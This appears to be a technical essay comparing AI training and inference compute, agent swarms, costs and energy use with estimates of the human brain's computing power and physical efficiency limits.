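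A hypothesis from METR links these gains to the break in OpenAI's loss curve. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a matching break in 2026. According to Techkoll, METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use extra tokens to work on a problem, and that how much of OpenAI's models' capability comes from this skill, and how much from lower loss, has varied over time. Capability could then rise steadily while loss stayed flat and later fell quickly. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation and have not tested it.

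In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to separate progress that comes from better prediction from other progress in open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). About half of the progress in these models therefore came without any improvement in prediction. Ivanov is not sure that the result applies to the leading closed models.

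Barnett and Besiroglu's direct approach relies on loss alone, so it would have treated GPT-4o and o3 as equally close to human-level work, which is a serious problem. They were right to doubt imitation, since reinforcement learning has turned out to produce some abilities with less compute. Kaplan thinks a model's loss gives a rough lower bound on what it can do, but no upper bound.

### The final run and the experiments before it

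A model's training compute normally means the compute used in the final training run that produced it. Before that run, developers test ideas at smaller scales, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu studied the accounts of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai and concluded that final runs use only a minority of the compute that companies devote to research and development.

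By a rough calculation, a run of 10^26 FLOP is small relative to the available hardware. NVIDIA's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s with two-byte numbers. At 40% utilisation, 25,000 H100s would take about 116 days to complete the run. The world's AI chips were equivalent to around 20 million H100s in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If they could all work on one run at the same utilisation, they would finish it in about three and a half hours. A developer with a twentieth of them would need about three days.

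The leading developers have far more computing power than a run of this size requires. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* shows that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, even though most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of that money goes to running models for customers and some to experiments.

Finding a training method takes more computation than repeating it, because many attempts fail. Repeating a known method might take less than 10^26 FLOP, and a competitor who learns which ideas worked can skip much of the search. Among the biological anchors, the experiments behind a model correspond to evolution rather than to a single lifetime, but no leading developer has published how much computation its experiments used in total.

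### 10^26 FLOP and the biological anchors

At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain would take about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred of the 32-year lifetimes in Cotra's raw calculation. The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's speed. It would take one lifetime at 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of the range from counting signals, and 10,000 lifetimes at 10^13 FLOP/s.

Cotra's published medians assume the methods of 2020, so a fair comparison must account for better algorithms. If methods improved threefold a year for six years, 10^26 FLOP in 2026 was equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 FLOP in 2020, or about 5 × 10^30 if they improved sixfold a year. The table divides each of these amounts by the medians of four anchors, so a value of 1 means a model has reached the anchor.

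| Anchor | Median (FLOP) | No adjustment | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, after Cotra's increase | 10^28 | 0.01 | 7 | 470 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 10^-5 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^-9 | 2 × 10^-6 | 2 × 10^-4 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10^-15 | 7 × 10^-13 | 5 × 10^-11 |

At either rate, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP exceeds the lifetime anchor. If that anchor were right, such a model would be transformative. No model has transformed the world yet, which is evidence against the anchor but doesn't refute it, because people might take years to put such a model to full use.

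Whether developers have reached the short-horizon anchor depends mostly on how fast algorithms have improved. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, would be about twice the anchor if it used 2026 methods and methods had improved sixfold a year. If they had improved threefold a year, the same run would be less than a twentieth of the anchor. Both conversions assume that gains measured on existing tests carry over to the abilities a transformative model would need, which nobody can check in advance.

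The uneven abilities of present systems limit any comparison of this kind. If a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP can do a task, then any anchor that is above 10^26 FLOP after conversion to current methods is too high for that task, and the evolution anchor is too high by more than ten orders of magnitude. This applies only to abilities that such models have shown. OpenAI's new results in mathematics are not evidence of what models can do with less than 10^26 FLOP, because the company has not published the training compute of the models that produced them.

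The amount of compute used so far doesn't set an upper limit on what is needed for tasks that current systems still do badly. Some of these tasks may need more compute, and others may need different data or an undiscovered training method. A child picks up everyday skills that models lack, while a model of 2026 has far more knowledge of most academic subjects than any adult. The figure of up to a hundred lifetimes of computation for such a model compares the computation behind two very different sets of abilities, so it doesn't measure how efficiently machines learn what people learn.

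## From human-level to superhuman

A developer with a human-level system and enough hardware could get superhuman results without a better model by running the system faster, running many copies at once, or letting it search and reason for longer on one problem. Bostrom uses "weak superintelligence" to mean an intellect with about the same abilities as a human brain but much greater speed. A "strong" superintelligence also has superior abilities, so it would outperform people even at the same speed.

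An emulated brain on a fast computer would be weakly superintelligent, and engineers might then make it strongly superintelligent by improving its design. If processor speed doubled every 18 months, a human-level program would run about 100 times as fast after ten years with no change to its software. It could then do a century of human work in a year, but it still couldn't do anything in that year that a person could not do in a century.

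Language models already write much faster than people. Claude Opus 5 generates 52.8 tokens, or about 40 words, per second, according to *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*. People read about four words per second and type about one. But a model may need far more words than a person to reach the same conclusion. A single copy is also hard to speed up, because each token depends on the one before. Batching makes adding copies much cheaper.

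### How many copies

The number of copies that a given amount of hardware can run is:

Copies = available FLOP/s ÷ FLOP/s per copy

Suppose a cluster delivers 10^26 FLOP in 90 days of training. Ninety days is about 7.8 × 10^6 seconds, so the cluster runs at 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If one copy needs 10^15 FLOP/s, the cluster can run about 13,000 of them. The answer changes in proportion to the cost per copy:

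| FLOP/s per copy | Where the figure comes from | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 × 10^12 | The larger Apertus model at ten tokens a second | 9 million |
| 10^13 | Carlsmith's low count of the brain's signals | 1.3 million |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's "more likely than not enough" | 13,000 |
| 10^17 | Carlsmith's high count of the brain's signals | 130 |
| 10^21 | Carlsmith's "unlikely to need more" | 0.013 |

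In the last row, running one copy would take 78 such clusters. Apertus shows how little arithmetic a language model needs, though it is not a human-level system. The formula also optimistically assumes that the copies fit in memory and use the chips as efficiently as training did.

Tom Davidson applied this method to GPT-4. He assumed a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, which implies hardware running at 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At 10^12 FLOP per token, that hardware could generate three million tokens per second. He allowed ten tokens per second for everything one person thinks, says and writes, which gives 300,000 copies. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data takes 100 times the compute to train but only ten times as much to run, so each such step multiplies the number of copies by ten.

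Other estimates are higher. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumed in 2024 that better algorithms would keep the cost per token flat, and expected perhaps 100 million human equivalents. Amodei wrote the same year of millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. In 2022, Karnofsky estimated several hundred million copies, each running for a year.

The estimates based on tokens assume that a model's token is worth as much as a person's. If the first human-level systems need 1,000 tokens where a person needs one, 100 million copies do the work of 100,000 people. The first such system might even need a whole cluster to work on one problem at human level, so only one copy could run at first. Its developers would probably find ways to reduce the computing power it needs, but nobody knows how quickly.

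Byrnes objects to counting only the hardware that trained the system. A company whose AI could do any remote job could outbid almost everyone else for computing power, so he divides the world's supply by 10^14 FLOP/s per copy. A supply equivalent to 20 million H100 chips could run about 200 million copies. One reply was that existing contracts would tie up much of this hardware at first. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) expects demand to limit the number of "digital minds" more than computing power does. He forecasts that there could be hundreds of millions of them by the early 2030s, but he includes virtual friends and game characters, many of which would do no skilled work.

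### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are models connected to tools and run in a loop, proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Whether this was possible had been an open question for roughly 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

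10,000 agents × 88 hours = 880,000 agent-hours

That is 440 working years of 2,000 hours. It is an upper limit because OpenAI moved some agents over from other problems partway through. An agent-hour also differs from an hour of a mathematician's work. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, or 41 per second each if all 10,000 ran throughout. A person producing Davidson's ten tokens a second would need about 1,800 working years to write that much. Neither figure measures how long human mathematicians would have taken to find the proof.

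OpenAI did not publish how much compute was used. If the model used a trillion parameters per token, which is only a guess, writing 130 billion tokens took 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1/300 of the compute for a 10^26 FLOP training run. The total is higher because agents also use compute to read papers, code and messages.

The cost allows a rough check. OpenAI executives put it in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites an outside estimate that a customer would have paid between several million and about ten million dollars, and that OpenAI's own cost was near one million. Denain and Wu convert between compute and money by combining a chip's hourly price with the hardware method of estimating compute. If an H100 costs $2 an hour, $10 million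 pays for five million chip-hours, or at most 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP at peak speed. Newer chips do more computation per dollar, but no chip runs at its peak for long. The search therefore probably took well under 10^26 FLOP, not counting the model's training.

The result doesn't show how much running more copies helps by itself, because OpenAI also used a better model. OpenAI describes this model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and replaced it with a further trained version during the effort. Staff also gave the agents a solution to a related problem on the Euler equations, and used another AI system to pass the best ideas between groups of agents. OpenAI has not reported how an older model would have done with 10,000 agents, or the new one with 100.

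Smaller efforts have also produced new mathematics. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours, which is at most 5,000 agent-hours. Gusev and Bernal Neira also describe a result that Anthropic reported in August 2026 on the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain points of a function all lie on one line. An unreleased version of Claude, coordinating about 60 agents, raised the share of these points proved to lie on that line from about 42% to more than 66%. It wrote about 31 million tokens, roughly 1/4,000 of the number in the Navier–Stokes effort.

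### Returns to longer reasoning

In many experiments, scores rise roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the spending on each problem (METR, 2026). If spending ten times as much adds ten points, going from 50 to 80 points takes 1,000 times the spending. Other results fit a power law, in which each doubling of spending improves performance by the same percentage. METR warns that there may be no consistent relationship.

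Repeated attempts can improve results faster when a computer can recognise a correct answer. If each independent attempt has a probability p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance and 500 give more than 99%. But if the model can't solve the problem, p is zero and more attempts don't help. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts aren't fully independent.

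METR measured these diminishing returns on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. It interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour. It then ran AI agents on the same problem. After spending more than $10,000, the agents had achieved only what people would have achieved with between zero and $3,000. On small budgets, though, the agents were better value than people.

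METR compares the agents to apple-pickers who can reach only some of the apples. A second run searches among the same easy improvements, so it doesn't double the gains. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 did not, so better models seem able to find harder improvements. METR expects agents to eventually stop falling behind at large budgets.

### Coordination

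Agents that work together use part of their computing budget to communicate. In the experiments in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), total reasoning turns grew as the number of agents to the power 1.724, so doubling the number of agents multiplied the turns by 3.3, or 65% more turns per agent. With a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four agents had too little left for reasoning.

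That limit doesn't apply to a developer who can raise the budget and keep messages rare. The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages, or about 270 each, which is roughly three an hour and one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote. They evidently worked mostly separately, which suits a search for a proof because many agents can try different approaches and only one has to succeed. Software is harder to divide up because the parts have to fit together, but *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) presents evidence that coordinating agents in a structured way can limit the overhead.

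### Sequence, checking and experiments

Extra copies of an AI system can't shorten a chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. If such steps take up 10% of a project's time, even unlimited copies can't finish it in less than 10% of the original time. A faster system can shorten the chain, but only by speeding up the steps that consist of computation. If 80% of a project's time goes to waiting for cells to grow or materials to age, even an infinitely fast system would need 80% of the original time.

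Experiments can also account for most of the cost. They made up 70–90% of it in most of METR's NanoGPT runs, although each was a computation lasting only a minute or two. METR thinks its agents ran more experiments than they needed, so a better set-up would lower that share. Gusev and Bernal Neira let agents work freely in six fields. Within weeks, the agents had produced a large body of research in five of them, spanning optimisation theory and physical science. In the sixth, they proposed laboratory experiments, which nobody had yet carried out.

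Someone also has to check the results. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in what they had reviewed, but estimated that a full review would take them months. They also report a survey of scientists in Britain and the United States, in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Checking is unusually easy in mathematics because a computer can check a formal proof. GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to formalise and verify the Navier–Stokes proof.

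When checking is unreliable, a longer search can produce false progress. Training times in the NanoGPT contest vary by chance, so an agent that tries many changes and keeps the fastest run will sometimes keep one that was only lucky. The apparently steady gains made by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 all disappeared when METR retested the final programs.

### Cost per task against human wages

If the Navier–Stokes effort cost between $1 million and $10 million, each agent-hour cost about $1 to $11, or more if there were fewer than 880,000 agent-hours. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares the cost of AI models with that of software engineers, at about $120 an hour. Ord used METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Ord divided the cost of reaching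 a horizon by its length to get a price per hour of human work. At their most economical, models ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3. Near the limit of what they could do, the price rose to about $120 for GPT-5 and $350 for o3. Ord warns that the prices used for OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several times too high.

The calculation also overstates what a typical task costs. To reach a horizon of two hours, a model has to succeed at some much longer tasks, and the budget must cover the most expensive of them. GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29. For newer models, successful tasks near the 50% horizon cost about 3% of what people would charge, and this share has not risen as the tasks have become longer. But models tend to succeed at the cheaper tasks of a given length, so the 3% may not apply to the tasks they fail.

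Reliability adds to the price. *Claw-Eval* tested agents on each task three times, and *Claw-Eval* (2026) gives the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of tasks solved every time:

| Model | Cost per attempt | Tasks solved all three times | Cost per task solved all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.63 | 70.8% | $2.67 |
| GPT 5.4 | $0.54 | 60.2% | $2.69 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.05 | 48.4% | $0.31 |

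At $120 an hour, $2.67 pays for 80 seconds of an engineer's time, so Opus 4.6 is cheaper on any task that takes the engineer longer than that. A full comparison requires estimating how long each task would take a person. *AlphaEval* (2026) has an AI model estimate the hours a qualified professional would need, has experts correct the estimate, and multiplies the hours by the local wage plus 30% for benefits in the United States or 45% in China.

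Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, concludes that agents mostly either do a task for less than a person would charge or can't do it at all. Most tasks that agents still fail would therefore require a more capable model, not just a larger budget. The comparison with wages favours agents because the test tasks are tidier than most jobs. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human standard is closer to a new hire or an outside contractor than to an experienced employee who knows the project.

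## Energy: the brain, the data centre and the physical limits

Energy use is a second way to compare people with machines, and unlike prices, it is subject to physical limits. An expert's brain uses about 160 watt-hours in an eight-hour working day (20 watts × 8 hours). An H100 chip at full power uses that much in 14 minutes.

### Where the brain's 20 watts go

The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses 20% of the body's energy, and closer to half in infants, according to Quanta Magazine. Gram for gram, it uses ten times as much energy as muscle (Balasubramanian, 2021, *Brain power*). Its cells break down glucose to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of their work.

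Neurons use much of this energy to stay ready to fire. They pump ions across their membranes to hold a stable voltage, which takes at least half of the brain's energy, according to Quanta Magazine. Carlsmith cites loose estimates that 40% of the brain's energy goes to tasks other than signalling, such as making proteins and fats. The neuroscientists David Attwell and Simon Laughlin attributed 80% of the ATP to signalling and its effects on the receiving cells. These estimates differ partly because some researchers count the energy used to hold the voltage as signalling.

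In *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimate that computation in the cortex uses 0.1 watts of ATP, while long-distance communication uses 3.5 watts, 35 times as much. Computation here means turning inputs into a different output, and communication means moving information unchanged, as the optic nerve does from the eye to the brain. The rest of the brain's 20 watts covers its other parts, maintenance, and the heat lost in turning glucose into ATP.

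The ratio of 35 depends on what counts as computation and what counts as communication. Levy and Calvert count spikes and the release of chemicals at synapses as communication, although many estimates of the brain's computing power count these same events as operations. It would therefore be a mistake to divide 10^15 FLOP/s by 0.1 watts and conclude that the brain performs 10^16 FLOP per joule, especially since the computation would be useless without the communication.

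Expensive communication may explain why neurons fire so rarely. A neuron could pass on the most information at about 250 spikes per second, but it gets the most information per unit of energy at fewer than ten. The average is about four, by Quanta Magazine's figures, and only a fifth of the spikes that reach a synapse cause it to release its chemicals. (Carlsmith's range for the firing rate is lower still, at 0.1 to 1.)

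Chips also spend most of their energy moving data. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules (2 × 10^-14 joules), while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much, according to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*. Some low-power designs therefore put memory and arithmetic side by side, as the brain does.

### The power needed for 10^15 FLOP/s

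With two-byte numbers, an H100 performs up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). The power needed for the rate that Carlsmith thought probably enough to match the brain is:

10^15 FLOP/s ÷ (1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule) ≈ 714 watts

That is 36 times the power of the brain, but the ratio changes with the estimate of the brain's speed:

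| FLOP/s needed to match the brain | Power at the H100's peak efficiency | Multiple of 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 7 watts | 0.36 |
| 10^15 | 714 watts | 36 |
| 10^17 | 71 kilowatts | 3,600 |
| 10^21 | 714 megawatts | 36 million |

If the lowest figure is right, chips already use less energy than the brain for the same work. Sharma concludes that the brain is far more efficient than current hardware, but his range for the brain starts at 10^15 FLOP/s, which excludes this possibility.

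Chips in use fall well short of their peak efficiency. Pretraining Apertus took about 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and 5 gigawatt-hours, or 3.7 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, about a quarter of the H100's peak. At that efficiency, 10^15 FLOP/s takes 2.7 kilowatts. Even so, efficiency has improved since 2020. GPT-3's training used over 1,000 megawatt-hours, according to *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, so it achieved at most 9 × 10^10 FLOP per joule.

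Energy efficiency also depends on the type of arithmetic. El Capitan gets only 5.9 × 10^10 FLOP per joule on the eight-byte numbers that scientific simulations use, so it would need 17 kilowatts for 10^15 FLOP/s. Estimates based on scientific supercomputers therefore make the brain look much more efficient than estimates based on AI chips do.

### The limit method

Physics limits how much computation a machine can do with a given amount of energy, if the computation erases information. Suppose a memory cell holds a 0 or a 1, and a computer resets it to 0 whichever it was. Two possible states have become one, so the cell's entropy, a measure of how many states it could be in, has fallen. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the computer must raise the entropy of its surroundings by releasing heat. The minimum is the Landauer limit, kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's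 constant and T the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, it is:

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit

A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most 20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21), or about 7 × 10^21, bits per second. Cold air around the head doesn't raise this limit, because the brain has to release its heat into blood and bone at body temperature.

Carlsmith's limit method uses this to estimate an upper bound on the computing power needed to match the brain. An ordinary FLOP on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and returns one, so it erases at least 8 bits unless the machine saves one of the inputs. An ideal computer that erases 8 bits per FLOP, running on the brain's power at the brain's temperature, could perform 7 × 10^21 ÷ 8, or about 10^21, FLOP/s.

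Real circuits also erase bits in intermediate steps. The most efficient multiplier in one comparison erases 8n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers. For 8-bit numbers that is 512 bits, which lowers the bound to about 10^19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives this figure little weight, because analogue circuits can multiply with four to eight transistors while digital ones need about 3,000, and the brain may not work like a digital multiplier.

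So far the calculation only shows what an ideal computer could do with 20 watts. Turning it into a bound on the computing power needed to match the brain requires assuming that each useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce such an operation. Carlsmith returns to the builder and the old bridge. If every brick needs a pound of mortar and the old bridge contains 100,000 pounds of it, then 100,000 bricks are enough for a new bridge, provided that the old one is made of brick. The builder couldn't work out how many bricks are needed from the amount of mortar in a steel bridge.

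The assumption about erasure can fail in principle. Finding the prime factors of RSA-240 took 900 years of processor time, but it could be done without erasing any bits, because multiplying the factors gives back the original number and so no information is lost. A brain that did much of its work without erasing bits could do more computation than the limit method allows.

Several experts told Carlsmith that this was unlikely. Someone deciding which way to dodge a flying rock reduces the light from trillions of photons to a choice between left and right, discarding nearly all the information. Jared Kaplan, then a physics professor, expected computing systems in general to erase about one bit per operation.

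Carlsmith finds the evidence about the brain's hardware more persuasive. A typical spike in the cortex releases 10^10 to 10^11 kT, mainly to pass on one simple signal. Even a single ATP molecule releases about 25 kT. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computation as one FLOP. The brain's 20 watts supplies at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second, which would limit its useful computation to the equivalent of 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The brain is also warm, its parts are large, and it relies on diffusion, which always increases entropy.

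But this argument compares a FLOP with the energy the brain uses, and does not need the Landauer limit. That is one reason Carlsmith does not consider the limit method airtight. Another is that Michael Frank, a researcher on low-energy computing, thinks some of the brain's processes might use almost no energy. Carlsmith still thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and expects even 10^21 to be more than enough.

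The limit also helps to interpret the highest estimates. Beniaguev and colleagues trained a network to imitate a neuron, and using it for every neuron in the brain would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If neurons performed that many ordinary 8-bit operations, they would erase at least 1.6 × 10^22 bits per second, more than twice what the limit allows at 20 watts. So either neurons compute in some other way, or the network is an inefficient description of what they do.

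### Reversible computing

A computer can avoid the Landauer limit if it never erases anything. An ordinary adder that turns 58 and 23 into 81 loses information, because many other pairs of numbers have the same sum. If the machine keeps the 58 along with the 81, it can recover the 23, so the step is reversible. The kept numbers would soon fill the memory, but the machine can copy out the final answer and then run the computation backwards. This returns the memory to its starting state without erasing anything. For long computations, this method takes only modestly more time and memory.

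Building such a machine is much harder than programming it. Every physical step must release almost no heat, and the machine can't correct a stray voltage by resetting it, because resetting uses energy. Carlsmith reports Frank's view that the biggest obstacle is the trade-off between energy and speed, since a circuit loses more energy the faster it switches. Frank knew of no fundamental limit on how far engineers could improve this trade-off, but expected it to take devices far more advanced than today's best chips.

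In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues confirmed the Landauer limit experimentally, using a tiny particle that could sit in either of two energy wells as a one-bit memory. Quantum computers are also reversible, but Kaplan described those of 2020 as very rudimentary. Neither the experiment nor these machines show that a reversible computer could run an AI model. An H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules per FLOP, roughly 250 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at room temperature, so ordinary chips could become far more efficient before they would need to be reversible.

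### How much better ordinary chips can get

The energy efficiency of conventional chips will probably stop improving long before it reaches the Landauer limit. Carlsmith, relying on a 2017 talk by Frank and a 2015 industry roadmap, reported that digital chips used 10^5 to 10^6 times the minimum energy per bit, and that engineers expected progress to level off at 10^3 to 10^5 times the minimum. Those ranges left room for anything from no improvement to a thousandfold one. At the 40% a year that Epoch AI found for leading AI chips, a thousandfold improvement takes about 20 years.

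Chips have already achieved some of that improvement. A V100 from 2017 performs about 3.3 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. According to Sharma, a Rubin chip draws 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, so at its peak of 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s it performs about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, six times as many. To perform 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, a chip would need 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, another 25-fold improvement. At 40% a year, that would take about ten years, if physics allows it.

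Recent gains in energy efficiency have come mostly from using less precise numbers. From NVIDIA's previous generation to Rubin, the rate of operations rose about 3.5-fold for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers but only 1.6-fold for 16-bit numbers, according to SemiAnalysis. Power per chip roughly doubled over the same period, so the FLOP per joule for 16-bit numbers did not improve and may have fallen. Lower precision saves energy because the work of multiplying two numbers grows with the square of their length. By the 8n² formula, a 16-bit multiplication erases 2,048 bits and a 4-bit one only 128. Developers can't keep shortening numbers for much longer, since a number needs at least one bit.

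However, peak figures don't reflect improvements in moving data. Sharma notes that Rubin's advantage appears mainly in whole systems, where faster memory and links reduce the energy this takes. Since moving data uses so much of the energy, a chip could become much more efficient in use even if its arithmetic did not.

*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* is far more pessimistic. It argues that artificial superintelligence is very unlikely in the foreseeable future because it would need far more energy than civilisation can supply, and that reversible computers are unlikely ever to run fast enough to help. Whether this is right depends on how much computing power a superintelligence needs. By Sharma's calculation, humanity's entire energy supply of 2 × 10^13 watts could power about 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s with current chips. A single emulation of the brain's chemistry, which the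 2008 roadmap put at 10^25 FLOP/s, would use half of that supply. At 10^15 FLOP/s per system, the whole supply could run 20 billion systems.

### Energy per answer and per task

Google (2025) estimated in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps uses 0.24 watt-hours, which a brain uses in 43 seconds. The figure includes idle machines and cooling, but not training or the user's device. The median is also a poor guide to long tasks, in which a model may write thousands of times as much text.

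The energy needed to generate the same text depends on how many users share the hardware. If one person had a whole Rubin chip to run the larger Apertus model, the chip would generate 137 tokens a second on about 2 kilowatts, or up to 15 joules per token. If enough users shared it to match the efficiency of Apertus's training, each token would take about 0.4 joules. A 500-token answer would therefore use between 0.05 and 2 watt-hours.

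The price of running an AI agent gives a rough upper limit on its energy use. An attempt at a Claw-Eval task cost $0.63 with Claude Opus 4.6. If all of that went on renting H100s at $2 an hour, it would pay for 19 minutes on one chip, which would use about 220 watt-hours. The real figure is probably lower, since the price also covers buildings, staff and profit. The same method gives at most 3.5 gigawatt-hours for the Navier–Stokes search, if it cost $10 million.

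| | Energy | Time a brain could run on it |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 watt-hours | 43 seconds |
| Expert's brain, one working day | 160 watt-hours | 8 hours |
| One Claw-Eval attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 | at most about 220 watt-hours | 11 hours |
| Navier–Stokes search | at most about 3.5 gigawatt-hours | 20,000 years |
| Pretraining Apertus | 5 gigawatt-hours | 28,500 years |

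The 160 watt-hours for the expert also leave out a lot. The rest of the body uses about four times as much energy as the brain, and the expert needs food and sleep outside working hours. Learning takes energy too. Over Cotra's 32 years from birth to peak productivity, a brain uses about 5.6 megawatt-hours. Apertus's pretraining used as much energy as 900 brains do over those 32 years, though a developer can copy the trained model to any number of machines. On the other hand, if demanding work adds only 5% to the brain's consumption, eight hours of it uses just 8 watt-hours more than eight hours of rest.

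None of these figures compares a person and a machine doing the same work. That would require measuring the electricity an AI agent uses, counting failed attempts, on tasks for which experts have also been timed.

### Data centres and the supply of power

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures reported in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (Enlit World, April 2026). That is an average of 55 gigawatts, about a third of the 160 gigawatts that all human brains use. Much of the data centres' electricity goes to ordinary computing, such as streaming video and processing payments. If governments follow their stated policies, the agency expects data centre use to reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase (*IEA Sees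 $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, Asianet Newsable, November 2026).

The largest sites are growing faster than the total. Since mid-2024, the power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. As of 2025, the power needed to train the leading models was doubling every year, because developers increased computing power faster than chips became more efficient.

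Nothing in these trends suggests that a lack of electricity has limited the largest training runs so far. At Apertus's efficiency, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 75 gigawatt-hours, or 35 megawatts for 90 days. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimated training compute for Grok 4, would take about 174 megawatts over the same period. Sharma puts the power of a single large AI data centre at a few hundred megawatts, which is enough for either run.

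Power limits how quickly developers can add hardware for experiments and customers. The International Energy Agency lists grid connection delays and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging among the constraints on growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can now support, and the agency does not expect all of them to go ahead.

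## Which kinds of hardware could do it

The most capable AI systems run on digital chips that specialise in multiplying matrices. Engineers have also built machines that compute with spikes, analogue currents, light, quantum states or living nerve cells. Some of these use much less energy on particular tasks, but none has run a system nearly as capable as the leading language models.

### GPUs and similar accelerators

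A graphics processing unit (GPU) contains thousands of simple arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction on different numbers at once. Chip makers developed it for video games, which repeat one calculation for every pixel. It suits matrix multiplication equally well, because each entry of the result is a separate sum of products. Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are more specialised. The first version had 65,536 multipliers in a 256 by 256 grid. Each multiplier passed numbers to its neighbours, so the chip could use a value up to 256 times after reading it from memory once.

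JUPITER, a public supercomputer at Jülich in Germany, has about 6,000 nodes with four NVIDIA processors each (von St. Vieth, 2025, *JUPITER*). Each processor includes an H100, so the machine has about 24,000 H100s, nearly as many as in the earlier example of a four-month training run. AI companies have larger clusters, some with 100,000 chips or more.

Memory bandwidth and power already limit these machines, and they run well below full speed on networks with few connections. Each of the other candidates is meant to remove one or more of these limits.

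### Neuromorphic chips

A neuromorphic chip copies two features of the brain. Each of its cores stores the connections of its own simulated neurons, so the data travels only a short distance. The neurons communicate by spikes, and a core that receives no spikes does almost nothing. If 2% of the neurons fire in a time step, the chip processes roughly 2% of the connections, while a GPU working on dense matrices processes them all. Speck, a small chip that combines a vision sensor with a spiking network, uses only 0.7 to 15 milliwatts on typical tasks, according to *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026).

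Intel's Loihi 2 chip has special circuits for simulating neurons, and its spikes can carry a number as well as signal that a neuron fired. Pereira (2024), in *Mainstream AI workloads too resource-hungry?*, describes Hala Point as Intel's largest neuromorphic computer. By Intel's figures, it combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, holds up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws at most 2,600 watts. Matching the brain's 10^14 synapses would take about 780 such machines, which together would draw up to about 2 megawatts, 100,000 times the brain's power.

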